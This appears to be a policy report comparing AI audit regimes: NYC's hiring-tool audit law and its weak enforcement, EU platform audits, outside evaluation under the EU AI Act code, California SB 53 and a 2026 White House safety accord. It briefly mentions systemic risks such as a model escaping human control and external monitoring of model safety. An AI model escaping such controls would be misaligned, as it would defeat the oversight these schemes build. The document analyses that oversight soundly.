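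Some tools only score applicants, and the employer decides who advances. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's.

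The law doesn't limit how far a tool's results can differ between groups. In the city's second example, 25% of Asian women score above the median on a test of "culture fit", compared with 75% of people in the highest-scoring groups, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish this result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

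### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

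These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have emailed its notices. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, because the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties because their managers say they give its scores different weight. When outsiders find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

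Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The sample was mostly employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops, warehouses or restaurants.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing low ratios for two groups, but they could not establish why.

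Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. That could mean most tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers with bad results kept them private. The second explanation is plausible because auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, but interviews can't establish how much selective publication affected the count.

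### What did the published audits show?

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This may be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386. Those 386 came from only 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. The later collection was also much larger. Where race was involved, 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio had a non-white group's rate below four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

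A larger problem is that auditors often didn't know the race or sex of the people the tool had assessed. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people whose sex was unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced them instead, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%, higher than the men's.

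Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. Up to 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing information belonged to the same group, which is very unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. A published ratio above 0.8 may therefore provide little reassurance, although the calculation doesn't show that the tools were biased.

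Other faults were easier to avoid. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no apparent connection to the tool's effect on real people. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic information for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

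Readers often can't tell whose applicants an audit describes, because the rules let employers that use the same tool share an audit based on their combined data. JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that contained some identical results, probably from the same underlying analysis. A JetBlue applicant would learn little from those results about how JetBlue uses the tool, especially since employers can set different passing scores.

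Some of these faults break the city's rules, but many don't. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data, so an audit may reveal a difference between groups that no one can explain.

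### How well did the city enforce the law?

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had looked at 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own formal checklist or consulted the city's technology office.

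The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but many never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of them. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool assessed them. A low number of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that employers were complying.

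The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because inspectors who see how managers use a score can challenge an employer's claim that the law does not cover the tool.

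The department also has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But the department must divide its attention among hiring tools, personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

A bill before the City Council, Introduction 2602, would go much further. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, says in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) that the bill would require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. The Chamber wants to limit this to clearly defined high-risk uses and replace approval with risk assessments and documentation. It also objects that several of the Council's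 AI bills would make companies comply with standards that nobody has written yet. Experience with Local Law 144 supports that objection, since auditors disagreed about how to calculate a ratio even though the city had defined it. It gives less support to the Chamber's preference for documentation, because employers' discretion over what to document was one of the law's main weaknesses.

### Large platforms in the European Union

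The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the company's main duties under the Act, including handling illegal content, explaining its recommendations and reducing risks to society. Many of these duties involve AI, because platforms use it to rank posts and remove material.

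The Digital Services Act gives auditors stronger access rights than New York's rules do. A platform must give them relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. TikTok could ban the simulated users that outside researchers created, but it can't block an auditor in the same way. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't.

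The first reports appeared in November 2024. One negative conclusion makes a report's overall opinion negative, so a platform that missed a single technical requirement gets the same overall opinion as one that failed on dozens of duties. The separate conclusions are therefore more useful than the overall opinion, especially for tracking one company over time.

Auditors can fairly easily check whether a platform meets some duties, such as having a working complaints system. It is much harder to judge whether its measures against a risk to elections or children's health are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires, because the Act sets no numerical target and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

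Audits are also only one source of enforcement, since a regulator with its own powers doesn't have to wait for an auditor. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue verification marks, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission opened that investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. The case doesn't show whether audits led other platforms to fix problems earlier.

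### Outside testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. A code of practice published in July 2025 does call for outside evaluation, and companies can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

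Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

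The first exception saves work on minor updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. The second is understandable because few organisations can test for these risks, but it gives a company little reason to offer terms that a good evaluator would accept. A developer that uses either exception must justify it in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question the decision.

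That report resembles a system card written for a more demanding reader. It includes available reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The public may see much less, since signatories have to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive information.

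The code also contains a form of the safe harbour that researchers had asked for. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing what they find. The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. This protects evaluators the company has selected, but not necessarily a teacher or tenant who tests the public product from an ordinary account.

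Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Evaluators appointed by the Commission would be the most independent in any of these schemes, because they would not depend on the developer for fees or future invitations to evaluate. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

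### American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could truthfully state that it used no third-party evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

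SB 53 makes a developer's own statements about catastrophic risk more trustworthy by forbidding materially false or misleading ones, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The penalty may discourage lies, but it doesn't help anyone discover an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's miscounted survey of its staff.

New York State's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model and takes effect in January 2027. Tomkowitz argues that the city should consider whether its own AI bills are still needed now that the state has acted. But because the state law relies on disclosure by the largest developers, it would not replace the outside validation in Introduction 2602.

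Illinois has also legislated on AI in hiring, but it does not require a yearly audit as New York City does. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers in Illinois must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use it in a discriminatory way. New York City's Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure such discrimination.

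### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically summarized the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the government was considering whether to make them legally binding.

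The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

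Under these deadlines, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, before any auditor has had time to test whether staff follow them. At that meeting, the committee could usefully ask about the auditor's contract and access, but it could not yet learn much about how well the controls work.

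The auditor's task is also unclear. The White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) instead describes the accord's outside auditors or evaluators as assessing whether a company's controls work. Someone who monitors models every day becomes part of the company's safety system, so somebody else would have to judge how good the monitoring is.

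Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by paying the firm that designed its controls to approve them, just as another could by hiring a strict evaluator with full access. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that such rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

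Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and rules that favoured accreditation could bring it business and exclude universities or non-profit organisations that know more about advanced models. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that costly requirements could shut out small developers. The complaint about missing definitions is still justified. New York City defined an independent auditor in some detail and still got audits based on random numbers, so an agreement with no definition is unlikely to produce better ones.

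### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who may do the work | What it covers | What the public sees | Role of affected people and lay testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Law 144 | Someone with no part in making or using the tool, no job with the employer or vendor, and no financial stake in either | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | A summary on the employer's website | Applicants get a notice and can complain |
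| Digital Services Act | A firm that does no related consulting for a year before or after, earns no fee tied to the result, and stays ten years at most | The platform's main legal duties | The report and the company's response, with redactions | Platforms should consult them about risks, but auditors need not |
| EU code for AI models | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security | Systemic risks of the most capable models | A summary, where necessary | Optional interviews, consultations and user feedback |
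| California's SB 53 | No audit required | The company's account of catastrophic risks and outside assessment | The framework and a report on each new model | Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state |
| White House accord | Not defined | Model safety and internal controls | No publication among the December commitments | None among the December commitments |

New York's rules and the EU's platform rules let the company choose and pay its auditor, and they define independence mainly by the auditor's other ties to the company. New York's definition would probably have ruled out the pymetrics study as an independent audit, because pymetrics employees were among its authors. It would probably not rule out a firm that hopes the same employer will hire it again the next year.

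Audits with a wider scope are harder to publish. New York's audits are narrow enough to fit on a web page, where anyone who finds them can check the arithmetic. The EU's model evaluations cover much more serious dangers, but their details may have to stay confidential. Without revealing anything that would help someone build a weapon, regulators could partly make up for the missing details by publishing who did each evaluation, what access they had, and whether the company used an exception.

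None of the five schemes requires an auditor to involve people without technical training. The EU code comes closest, because it lists interviews with lay people, community consultations and user feedback among the ways a company can learn about risks, but a company may choose other methods. The code also focuses on large-scale dangers, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that mixes up two Hawaiian stories.

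The students who tested Local Law 144 show what non-specialist testers could contribute. They often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding a notice or an audit. When they thought they had found an audit, they were right only 31% of the time, because employers' websites also contained diversity statements, privacy notices and pay reports that looked similar. A specialist who knew the law's wording might have recognised the right document at once and not noticed that job applicants couldn't. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency run a public collection of all audits and that every employer post its audits at a standard web address on its site. Both changes would be cheap and could be made without agreement on what a fair algorithm is.
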